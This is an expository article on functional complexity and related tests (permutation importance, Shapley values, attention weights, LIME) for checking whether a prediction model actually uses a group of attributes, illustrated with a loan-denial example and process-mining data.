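# Functional complexity: permuting a group of attributes to test whether a model uses them

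## Background: attributes, predictions and explanations

Functional complexity measures how far a machine-learning model's predictions depend on a chosen group of its inputs. An analyst randomly replaces the values of the whole group and counts how many predictions change category. Stevens and De Smedt (2022), in *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, gave the measure this form for models that forecast how business processes end. They wanted a way to check explanations of predictions. These explanations often list inputs with a weight for each, but a heavily weighted input may have no effect on what the model computes.

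Suppose a bank trains a model to predict whether it will deny a loan application. The model receives the amount requested, the purpose of the loan, the steps staff have completed so far and the officer who handled each step. For one application, the model predicts a denial, and the explanation gives the officer the largest weight. If the model does rely on the officer, the same application might have received a different prediction with another officer, and the bank has a fairness problem. Otherwise, the explanation is misleading and has led the bank to investigate the wrong attribute.

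To test whether the model uses the officer's identity, the bank can change the officer, leave everything else the same, and run the model again. This is easy for one input in one application. It is harder when the bank wants an answer for the whole model, when the officer's identity is spread over a hundred columns of a table, or when some officers only see certain kinds of file.

### From attributes to a label

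A model is a function $f$ that takes a row of attributes $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$, one for each input column, and returns a number $f(x)$, the model output. In the loan example, the output is an estimated probability of denial. The bank compares it with a threshold $\tau$ to get the predicted label, which is "denied" if $f(x) > \tau$ and "accepted" otherwise. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017), a benchmark of 24 such prediction tasks, used the common default of $\tau = 0.5$.

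The output can change a lot without changing the label. If applications are denied above 0.5, a rise from 0.55 to 0.95 leaves the label at "denied", while a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 flips it. A test that counts label changes will miss the first rise and detect the second, which matters when interpreting functional complexity.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose two applications that the bank denied have outputs of 0.8 and 0.4, and two that it accepted have outputs of 0.6 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5 the model gets two of the four labels wrong; at 0.3 it gets one wrong. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a denial) has a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one. In the example, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A model that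 ranks cases at random has an AUC of about 0.5.

AUC also remains informative when one outcome is rare. In one hospital billing task used by Teinemaa and colleagues, only 5% of cases are positive, so a model that labels every case negative is 95% accurate but useless, and its AUC is 0.5. But a high AUC is evidence only about the ranking, so the bank can't learn from it which attributes produced that ranking.

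### Coefficients, Shapley values and attention weights

An attribution is the weight an explanation gives to an attribute. Its source depends on the model and the method.

The weights in a logistic regression are part of the model, which computes the sum $b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p$ and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The weight, or coefficient, $w_j$ is the amount that one extra unit of attribute $j$ adds to the sum. Coefficients therefore depend on units. A loan amount in euros gets a coefficient a thousand times smaller than the same amount in thousands of euros. For this reason, *Variable's Importance*, a textbook chapter, suggests the normalised coefficient as a measure of importance.

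Most models have no such list of weights, but Shapley values, which come from game theory, provide one without looking inside the model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from the average output over all cases, reveals the attributes of one case one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected output. These changes can depend on the order, so the method averages them over all orders. Suppose the average output is 0.3 and the output for one application is 0.8. Revealing the loan amount first moves the expected output to 0.4, and revealing the number of phone calls then moves it to 0.8. In the other order, the calls move it to 0.6 and the amount moves it to 0.8. The amount gets the average of 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.15, and the calls get the average of 0.4 and 0.3, which is 0.35. Together they add up to the 0.5 difference between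 this application's output and the average. For a linear model with independent attributes, the Shapley value is $w_j(x_j - \mathrm{E}[x_j])$, the coefficient times the difference between the attribute's value and its mean, so the two kinds of attribution are closely related in that case.

Attention weights belong to certain neural networks that read a sequence, such as the words of a text or the steps of a loan file. The network computes a score $e_i$ for each position and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

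$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp e_i}{\sum_k \exp e_k}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three steps become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network combines its internal representations of the steps in those proportions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether such weights indicate importance by altering them in text classifiers. They found attention to be only a noisy guide to what affects the prediction.

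### Readable and faithful explanations

An explanation can be easy to read but wrong about the model. Stevens and De Smedt give the example of a rain forecast with the explanation "if the grass is green, it will rain". Anyone can understand this explanation, but it has nothing to do with how the forecast was made. Readability has simple measures, such as parsimony, the number of attributes with a non-zero weight. Faithfulness, how well the explanation reflects what the model computes, is much harder to measure.

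People's responses to an explanation do not show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the system than without it, because they would learn that highlighted content words go with correct answers, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model made its prediction. The worst case they describe is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning. They also want explanations to be testable on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and they expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

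US creditors that deny an application must also, by law, state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take this to mean that the reasons must be faithful to the model. They note that the requirement remained in force after federal guidance on how it applies to complex algorithms was withdrawn in 2025. If the bank's notice gives the officer, or a proxy for the officer, as a reason, somebody should be able to show that the model scored that factor.

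There is less agreement on how to show it. Two common measures are sufficiency, which is whether the prediction holds when only the highlighted inputs remain, and comprehensiveness, which is whether it weakens when those inputs are removed. Suppose a model predicts denial if the amount is very high or if staff have called three times about missing documents, and one application meets both conditions. An explanation that names only the calls passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the amount alone keeps the prediction in place. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the disagreement comes from different readings of what an explanation claims. "The officer matters" could mean that the officer is enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on the officer, which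 is what shuffling is meant to test.

### Permutation importance

The best-known shuffling test is permutation importance. Shuffle the values of one attribute among the cases, leave the other columns as they are, and see how much worse the model gets:

$$PI_j = \text{error after shuffling attribute } j \;-\; \text{error before}$$

Here is a toy version of the loan model with four applications. The model outputs 0.2, plus another 0.2 for each call about missing documents, and the threshold is 0.5.

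| Application | Calls | Officer | Output | Predicted label | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Jansen | 0.2 | accepted | accepted |
| B | 1 | Jansen | 0.4 | accepted | accepted |
| C | 2 | Visser | 0.6 | denied | denied |
| D | 3 | Visser | 0.8 | denied | denied |

All four labels are right, so the error is 0. Suppose a shuffle turns the calls column into 3, 1, 0, 2. The output is now 0.8 for application A and 0.2 for C, both on the wrong side of the threshold, while B and D keep their labels. The error rises to 2 out of 4, so the importance of the calls is 0.5. Shuffling the officers changes nothing because the formula doesn't use the officer. The officer's importance is therefore 0, even though the officer's name predicts the outcome perfectly in these four rows.

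The result depends on the particular shuffle. Reversing the calls column makes all four labels wrong, while a shuffle that leaves every value in place makes none wrong. The result averages 0.5 over all 24 possible shuffles. *Variable's Importance* therefore advises repeating the procedure, and notes that one can shuffle a group of related attributes instead of a single one.

The idea goes back to *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001). A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data, that vote on the answer. Breiman shuffled the values of one attribute at a time among the cases not used to train a given tree, and recorded how much the share of wrong votes rose. In one example, the forest classified members of Congress as Republican or Democratic by their positions on 16 issues. Shuffling the positions on one issue tripled the error. A forest trained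 on that issue alone did about as well as one trained on all 16.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the method from trees to any model by shuffling the inputs to the trained model. They call the result model reliance and usually write it as a ratio of errors. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling the attribute doesn't increase the error, and 2 means that it doubles the error. The toy model has no error before shuffling, so only the difference in errors works there. Instead of shuffling once at random, they combine each case with every other case's value. For the calls column that makes 12 combinations, 8 of them with a wrong label, so the error is two thirds. This is higher than 0.5 because no case gets its own value back.

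Both versions measure loss of accuracy, which is not quite what the bank asked about. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, show the difference with a simulation. They trained a model on 20 attributes of pure noise, unrelated to the target. The model overfitted, picking up accidental patterns in its small training set. On fresh data, permutation importance rated all the attributes irrelevant because none of them improved accuracy, but Shapley values showed that the model's output still depended on them. Predictions could likewise vary with the officer without becoming more accurate on average, and a permutation importance of zero would not rule that out. Functional complexity compares the predictions before and after the change, without using the true outcomes.

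### Event logs and how they become tables

The loan example comes from predictive process monitoring, a field that tries to predict how a running process will turn out. Its data come from event logs. Each event in a log has an activity, a time, the case it belongs to (such as one loan application) and usually some further details. The events of one case, in order of time, form a trace, and a log is a collection of traces.

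Researchers sort the contents of a log into control-flow, case and event attributes. Control flow covers the activities, such as creating an offer, calling the applicant or checking for fraud. Case attributes, such as the amount requested or the purpose of the loan, stay fixed for the whole case. Event attributes, such as the officer, can change from one step to the next.

Many studies use van Dongen's *BPI Challenge 2017*, a log of the applications filed through a Dutch financial institution's online system in 2016. In *Stairway to value*, Rodrigues, Almeida and colleagues count 31,509 applications and 26 types of activity, with the responsible employee recorded for every event. They also found that employees specialise. Three of them handled 86% of the steps that assess potential fraud, and one group of ten accounted for most of the denials. In data like these, an employee's name helps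 predict an application's outcome even if the employee had no influence on it, so an explanation that stresses the employee is quite believable.

Most models need table rows of a fixed length as input, but traces vary in length. The usual solution is to summarise the trace, which Teinemaa and colleagues call aggregation encoding. Each activity gets a column that counts how often it has occurred. Each value of a categorical event attribute also gets a count column, so there is one column per officer. A numeric event attribute becomes its minimum, maximum, mean, sum and standard deviation. A categorical case attribute becomes a set of 0/1 columns, one for each possible value, and a numeric case attribute stays unchanged. One example is an application for €15,000 to buy a car. Jansen created the application and made an offer of €10,000. Visser then made an offer of €14,000 and called about missing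 documents.

| Group | Some of the columns in the row |
|---|---|
| Control flow | create application = 1, create offer = 2, call about documents = 1, check for fraud = 0 |
| Event | Jansen = 2, Visser = 2, offer minimum = 10,000, offer maximum = 14,000, offer mean = 12,000, offer sum = 24,000 |
| Case | amount requested = 15,000, purpose car = 1, purpose home improvement = 0 |

This encoding loses the order of the steps, so a call before the first offer gives the same counts as a call after the second. Recurrent neural networks do not need it, because they take the events one by one and so keep the order. One case also produces several rows, because the bank wants its prediction while the application is still open. Analysts therefore cut each finished trace down to its first event, its first two events and so on, and use each prefix as an example.

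Encoding can turn one attribute into many columns. One of the building-permit logs in the benchmark by Teinemaa and colleagues has 396 different activities, so control flow alone takes 396 count columns. In the Dutch loan log, which has more than 140 employees, recording who handled a step can take over a hundred columns. If an analyst shuffles only the column for Visser, the columns for Jansen and the other officers stay the same, and the analyst learns very little about whether the officer matters to the model. To find out, the analyst has to change all the officer columns together, as one attribute group.

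## What it means to use an attribute, and how explanations credit unused ones

Before the bank changes all the officer columns together, it has to decide which result would show that the model uses the officer. "Uses" can mean several things, and a model may use the officer in one sense but not another.

### Three strengths of use

The weakest claim allows any conceivable input. A model uses attribute $j$ in this sense if there are two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in attribute $j$ and have different outputs:

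$$f(x) \neq f(x') \quad \text{where } x_k = x'_k \text{ for every } k \neq j$$

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls an attribute a dummy if changing it alone never changes the model's output, including on inputs whose values never occur together in practice. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives the same definition but calls the attribute an "independent variable" of the function. This is unrelated to statistical independence.

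A stronger claim requires both inputs to be realistic. Suppose Visser handles only car loans, and the model ignores the officer except to add 0.3 to the output when Visser's name appears on a home improvement application. The model uses the officer on conceivable inputs but not on realistic ones, since no real application triggers the rule. If the bank moves Visser to home improvement next spring, the model will use the officer on realistic inputs too.

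One can also require the change to move the output across the threshold, so that $f(x) > \tau \geq f(x')$. The toy model from the previous section had outputs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for zero to three calls. If it also adds 0.05 whenever Visser handled the file, every output depends on the officer, but no label does, because even 0.4 rises only to 0.45, which is still below the threshold of 0.5. Anyone making a claim about labels still has to specify whether it allows any conceivable input or only realistic ones.

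One pair of inputs is enough to prove that a model uses an attribute in any of these senses, but proving that it doesn't is harder. An analyst who tries a thousand pairs and sees no change can't be sure about the next one, unless the formula is simple enough to read or there are few enough combinations to try them all.

### Use, information and cause

In the Dutch loan log, an employee's name carries information about the outcome even if a given model has no column for it and the employee did not influence the decision.

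König (2023), in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, distinguishes between changing an input to the model, observing a value, and changing something in the world. To change the input, the bank overwrites the officer's name in the table and runs the model again. To observe, it compares the denial rates of files that different officers handled. To change the world, it gives the file to another officer and waits for the decision. König's own example is a model that diagnoses a disease from its causes and symptoms. Treating a symptom changes the model's diagnosis because the symptom is an input, but the patient still has the disease.

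Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give each of these questions its own definition of an irrelevant attribute and construct small cases in which the answers differ. One of these cases can be restated as a joint loan with two applicants. Suppose the bank denies the loan if exactly one of them has signed, and each signs with probability one half, independently of the other. The first signature alone gives no information about the outcome, since the denial rate is 50% with or without it. The two signatures together determine the outcome. An analyst who screens attributes one at a time would therefore discard both signatures, even though a model needs both to predict perfectly.

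An attribute can also cause the outcome without adding information. If missing documents lead to phone calls, and only the calls directly affect the decision, then missing documents cause denials. But someone who already knows the number of calls learns nothing more about the decision from the missing documents.

Raskutti and colleagues interpret the competing definitions of fairness in the same way. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as ethnicity. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing the attribute in the world would not change the predictions. If a bank deletes the ethnicity column, the model can't use it, but the model may still fail both requirements because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity.

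### Two attributes that are always equal

A pair of identical columns puts the definitions under the most strain. Suppose the bank's table contains the number of calls twice, once from the phone system ($x_1$) and once from the case file ($x_2$), and the two never differ. Three models then make the same predictions:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Occurs in the data? | $f = x_1$ | $g = x_2$ | $h = \frac{1}{2}x_1 + \frac{1}{2}x_2$ |
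|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The models have the same outputs, labels and AUC on the rows that occur, so more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. Their outputs on the rows that don't occur show that $f$ uses only the phone system, $g$ uses only the case file, and $h$ uses both.

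If only realistic inputs count, none of the three models uses either column, because no two realistic rows differ in just one column. Yet all three models depend on the number of calls. Treating the two columns as a group resolves this, since changing both from 0 to 1 is realistic and changes every model's output from 0 to 1. Convenience is therefore not the only reason to test groups. When attributes always change together, it only makes sense to ask whether a model uses them as a group on realistic inputs.

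Raskutti and colleagues use model $h$ to distinguish whether a model uses an attribute from whether the attribute adds information. Each column is redundant once the other is known, so each is irrelevant by a statistical standard. Yet the output rises from 0 to 1 if $x_1$ goes from 0 to 2 while $x_2$ stays at 0.

When attributes are strongly correlated but not exact copies, realism is a matter of degree. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ then has a standard deviation of about 0.45. For an input with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -2$, the difference is 4, about nine standard deviations from its mean. Such an input is possible, but no data set will contain it. The analyst has to choose how unlikely an input must be to count as unrealistic.

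### How a Shapley value credits an unused attribute

The recipe for Shapley values reveals a case's attributes one at a time, but it doesn't settle what to assume about those that are still hidden. Write $S$ for the revealed attributes and $v(S)$ for the expected output. The conditional version averages over cases that share the revealed values. The marginal version averages over all cases, regardless of the revealed values:

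$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathrm{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathrm{E}[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$$

Take the model $f(x) = x_1$, which doesn't use $x_2$ in any sense, and two standard normal inputs with correlation $r$. For such inputs, someone who knows only $x_2$ should expect $x_1$ to be $r x_2$. The expected outputs are:

| Revealed | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
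| nothing | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $r x_2$ | $0$ |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

There are two orders, each with a weight of one half. The conditional attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - r x_2) = x_1 - \frac{r x_2}{2}$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(r x_2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_1) = \frac{r x_2}{2}$$

At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $r = 0.9$, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are 0.55 and 0.45, so nearly half the credit goes to $x_2$, which isn't in the formula. $x_2$ gets this credit only from the order in which it is added first. Because it is correlated with $x_1$, knowing it raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for $x_1$ to add. In the marginal version, $x_2$ alone leaves the expected output at 0, so $\phi_2 = 0$ and $\phi_1 = x_1$ whatever the correlation.

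The conditional result can look even odder. When $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output equals the average, so there is nothing to explain, yet the attributions are $-0.45$ and $0.45$, as if two effects had cancelled out.

None of this depends on normal distributions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, get the same effect with two binary attributes that are always equal. When both are 1, the unused attribute gets a credit of 0.25, the same as the attribute the model uses. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove a version of this for models that predict the time until an event such as a death. They split the model's output into a component for each attribute. If an attribute has no direct effect on the risk but depends on one that does, its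 marginal component is zero but its conditional component is not.

It also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten attributes of 442 diabetes patients, and the fitting method kept only three: body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Shapley values gave weight to the other seven as well. This was partly an estimation problem. Estimating these values requires cases that share the revealed attribute values, and when attributes are finely measured, the patient being explained may be the only such case. The first attribute revealed then identifies the patient and moves the expected output to the model's output for that patient. Since each of the ten is revealed first equally often, all ten get the same weight, whatever the model computes.

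Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that an explanation can credit an attribute that isn't one of the model's inputs. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. They then computed conditional Shapley values for those four attributes plus BMI. BMI received credit because it correlates with the model's inputs.

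The marginal version isn't a complete test of use either. In a linear model, the loan amount gets a Shapley value of zero for an applicant who requests exactly the average amount, however large the coefficient. The marginal version can also credit an attribute that is irrelevant to a predicted label. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes an attribute that is never necessary to keep or change a particular prediction but still has a positive Shapley value for it. Shapley values average over many inputs, so an attribute can get credit for its effect on inputs other than the one being explained.

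The version an analyst gets may depend on the software. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular program for models built from decision trees, use the marginal version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

### The dispute over the model and the data

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the 0.45 is a mistake. Janzing and colleagues argue that it is, from three premises. First, an attribution should measure how far each input is responsible for an output, compared with what the input could have been instead. Second, a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, because the computer calculates the output only from the numbers in the table. They use separate symbols for a person's true attribute and the number that goes into the model. Third, entering a different number in one column leaves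 the other columns unchanged. It follows that the hidden columns should keep their ordinary joint distribution, without any adjustment for the revealed values, which is the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee had defined Shapley values with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the definition was wrong and that marginal expectations are the right choice.

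They also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and smartphone measurements, and the marginal values came closer to each attribute's true contribution. But they defined the true contribution as the coefficient times the attribute's distance from its mean, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value itself. The experiments could therefore hardly have favoured the alternative, and the case for marginal values depends on its premises.

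Critics mostly object to changing one column while leaving the rest unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who had risk management in mind. They objected that the model then has to produce outputs for combinations of values that never occur, and that highly correlated attributes can get implausibly large weights as a result.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If $x_1 = x_2$ in all real cases, adding any multiple of $x_1 - x_2$ to a model's formula changes no real prediction. Infinitely many formulas therefore produce the same behaviour, and since only the behaviour affects the people the model judges, an explanation should be the same for all of these formulas. Conditional Shapley values, unlike marginal ones, meet this requirement because they use only the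 model's outputs on realistic inputs.

Frye and colleagues tested this with a sensitive attribute, sex. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original in 98.5% of cases. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. An auditor with only the marginal values would have cleared a network that treats men and women almost as the original did. The two explanations don't contradict each other. The altered network makes little or no use of the sex column, but its predictions still vary with sex because other columns reveal it.

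It therefore matters whether $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ are one model or two, although the difference has no practical effect while the phone system and the case file agree. If the phone system breaks down and records no calls, $f$ gives every application the lowest output, while $g$ works as before. König gives a similar example, $f(x) = x_1 + c x_2 - c x_3$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nearly equal and unrelated to the outcome. The last two terms almost cancel on realistic data, so someone who wants to know what predicts the outcome can ignore them, but they matter to someone who wants to know whether the model will still work if the data change. With $c = 5$, a gap of 1 between $x_2$ and $x_3$ shifts the output by 5.

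Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the attributes by each kind of Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is close to guaranteed for a linear model, since the marginal value is exactly the change that setting an attribute to its average would produce. But a rejected applicant cares about that change, and following the conditional ranking would waste effort on attributes the model ignores.

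Their other experiment was about a scientist who wants to learn about cancer and doesn't care about any one model. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it credited genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. But conditional values were not the only way to share out the credit. An Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated attributes, did about as well with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, while part of the conditional computation took six hours.

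Others don't accept the division into two camps. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data, and splits them into a direct effect and an indirect effect through dependent attributes. In the example with $r = 0.9$, all of the 0.45 for $x_2$ is indirect. The split removes the ambiguity, but it implies that the undivided value doesn't show whether the model uses the attribute. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, based on changes in the world. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a common cause, changing $x_2$ doesn't change $x_1$, and the result equals the marginal value. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, $x_2$ gets credit.

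The conditional version also doesn't make rankings more reliable when correlated attributes matter equally. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, if two such attributes also have symmetric causal roles, models with the same loss can rank them in opposite orders under conditional Shapley values too. In the two-attribute example, at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 0.55 and 0.45 under the model $f = x_1$, and 0.45 and 0.55 under $g = x_2$. The order flips, though the gap is smaller than in the marginal version.

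The bank wants to know whether another officer's name would have changed the prediction. Because this question is about changing an input, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument here. A conditional attribution can't answer the question, however accurately it is estimated. But the objection about unrealistic combinations applies to any test that changes one column alone, including shuffling.

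### Direct and associative importance

Scores that describe a whole model can also be marginal or conditional. Gevaert and Saeys sort 26 attribution methods partly by how they remove an attribute, and both options recur throughout the list. Permutation importance is marginal.

König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) define the two sides in general terms in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*. Direct importance is the rise in error from replacing one attribute's column with random values that are independent of everything else, while keeping the other columns the same. Associative importance is the fall in error from starting with random values in all columns and then redrawing them to fit the true value of one attribute, which also makes columns correlated with that attribute more accurate.

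Both can be computed in the running example. Suppose the outcome and the model $f$ both equal $x_1$, and the error is the mean squared difference between them. If a random, independent value replaces $x_1$ in the model, the error is 2, because the difference between two independent standard normal values has a variance of 2. If the replacement comes from cases with the same value of $x_2$, the error is $2(1 - r^2)$, or 0.38 at $r = 0.9$.

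| Attribute | Direct importance | Associative importance |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 − 0.38 = 1.62 |

König and colleagues prove that non-zero direct importance implies that the model uses the attribute on the combinations that independent draws can produce, though these combinations may be unrealistic. They also prove that non-zero associative importance implies that the outcome depends statistically on the attribute, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it. A direct importance of zero doesn't rule out use, as the overfitted model in the previous section showed.

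Their main illustration is a model that uses postcode and job experience. It doesn't use ethnicity, but ethnicity correlates with postcode, so it has associative importance but no direct importance. These two scores don't show which of the model's columns carries the information about ethnicity, so König and colleagues break the scores down further. In one simulation, a prostate cancer model received a biomarker and how much each patient cycled. PSA, a blood marker that rises with cycling, had wrongly influenced the training labels. The model had no PSA column and used cycling as a substitute. The breakdown traced all of cycling's permutation importance to PSA, which suggests removing the cycling column. An audit of the loan model could use the same method to find columns that stand in for the officer.

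### Attention weights and the count of used attributes

A coefficient or a marginal Shapley value can be exactly zero, so counting the non-zero weights, as parsimony does, can separate some attributes from others in those explanations. It can't do so for attention weights, because the formula for them, known as softmax, is built from exponentials, and the exponential of any finite number is positive. A step whose score is 20 below another's still gets about two billionths of the other's weight. The count therefore includes every step or attribute that received a weight, and all of them are treated as used. A cut-off such as 0.01 would give a smaller count, but the count would depend on the cut-off chosen.

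A large attention weight doesn't prove much either. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of one number per step, using the three steps with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the numbers are 0, 0 and 1, the output is 0.09 and comes entirely from the step with the smallest weight. The first step contributes nothing to the sum, but it is still used, because if its score fell from 2 to 0, the third step's weight and the output would both rise to 0.21.

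In 2019, researchers who work on language began debating this. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of importance: gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes with each input, and the effect of leaving out one word at a time. Both measures often differed from attention. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different attention weights that barely changed a prediction. Stevens and De Smedt, who review this literature as a warning for process prediction, add that leaving out one attribute at a time agrees better with gradients than attention does. Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weights to zero and often had to remove many of them before the decision changed.

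Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one prediction at a time, with the rest of the network fixed, and Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a trained model might never produce such weights. They instead trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention. On some of the tasks, equal weights for all words worked nearly as well as learned ones, so those tasks could show little about attention. On others, a simpler model did better with the original weights than with the alternative ones. This suggests that learned attention picks out words that carry information about the outcome. It is weaker evidence that the network uses those words because, as with conditional Shapley values, a word can get credit for carrying information that the network doesn't take from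 it.

In the later paper *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to put very little attention on certain words, such as gendered words when the task was to predict people's occupations. The classifiers still relied heavily on those words and lost little accuracy. Attention weights, whether near zero or positive, therefore don't prove whether a model uses a word.

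### Surrogate models

A local surrogate can credit an unused attribute in another way. A local surrogate is a simple model that an analyst fits to the outputs of a complicated one around a single case. The best-known method, LIME, creates random variants of the case, runs the complicated model on them and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the closest variants. It uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

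Suppose the complicated model is $f = x_1$, and all the variants have $x_1 = x_2$. Then $x_1$ and $\frac{1}{2}x_1 + \frac{1}{2}x_2$ fit equally well. Many linear fits include a ridge penalty, which favours a small sum of squared coefficients. That sum is 1 for the true formula and 0.5 for the shared one, so the surrogate splits the weight equally and credits $x_2$. LIME's standard version for tables avoids this by varying the columns independently, but the resulting variants are unrealistic. Making them more realistic brings the ambiguity back. The Elastic Net in the gene experiment also spread weight over correlated columns, but it was the model itself, not a surrogate, so it did use every gene to which it gave weight.

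## The functional complexity measure, step by step

Shapley values, attention weights and surrogate models can all credit an attribute that the model ignores, so a test of use has to run the model itself. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes such a test, though its purpose is to measure how complicated a model is, because charts and importance scores become longer and less reliable when a model uses many attributes in complicated ways. Its section "Functional Complexity" defines three measures that depend only on how a model's outputs respond to its inputs, so they apply equally to a linear formula, a random forest and a neural network.

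### Counting the attributes a model uses

Functional complexity descends from the measure they call the number of features used. For each attribute in turn, the procedure is:

1. Draw $M$ cases at random from the data and copy them.
2. In each copy, replace the attribute's value with a different value that occurs elsewhere in the data.
3. Run the model on the originals and on the copies.
4. If the output differs for at least one of the $M$ pairs, add one to the count.

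The measure compares outputs, not labels, so a change from 0.55 to 0.56 counts as a difference. Each pair with different outputs proves that the model uses the attribute on possible inputs, though not necessarily on realistic ones.

The count can't be too high if the model always returns the same output for the same input, because replacing an attribute the model doesn't use can't change the output. But it can be too low if the test misses an attribute that rarely affects the output. Suppose a decision tree uses the officer only when the loan is very large, so that just 5% of random replacements change the output. The chance that none of the $M$ replacements changes the output is $0.95^M$, which is 60% for 10 cases, 8% for 50 and practically zero for 500.

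Molnar and colleagues checked the procedure on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 attributes. They trained models for which they could read off the true number of attributes used. Three decision trees used 1, 2 and 4 attributes, and six linear models, with penalties of different strengths on their coefficients, used between 0 and 13. They repeated each estimate 100 times. For the linear models the count was right every time. For the trees it was off by an average of 0.280 attributes with 10 cases, 0.020 with 50 and 0.000 with 500.

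In the linear models, one case is enough to detect an attribute with a non-zero coefficient, because any change to its value changes the output. In a tree, the output can change only if the case reaches a split on that attribute and the new value falls on the other side of the split. The trees in the check were small, and a large model may contain attributes that affect the output much more rarely. *R/FunComplexity.R*, from a copy of the 2019 code, sets $M$ to 500 by default. If one replacement in a thousand changes the output, a test with 500 cases misses the attribute 61% of the time.

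The count also doesn't show how much each attribute matters. On a superconductor data set with 81 attributes, a decision tree used 8 of them, a penalised linear model used 50 and a random forest used all 81. An attribute that shifts the forest's output by a millionth counts as much as one that determines most of its predictions.

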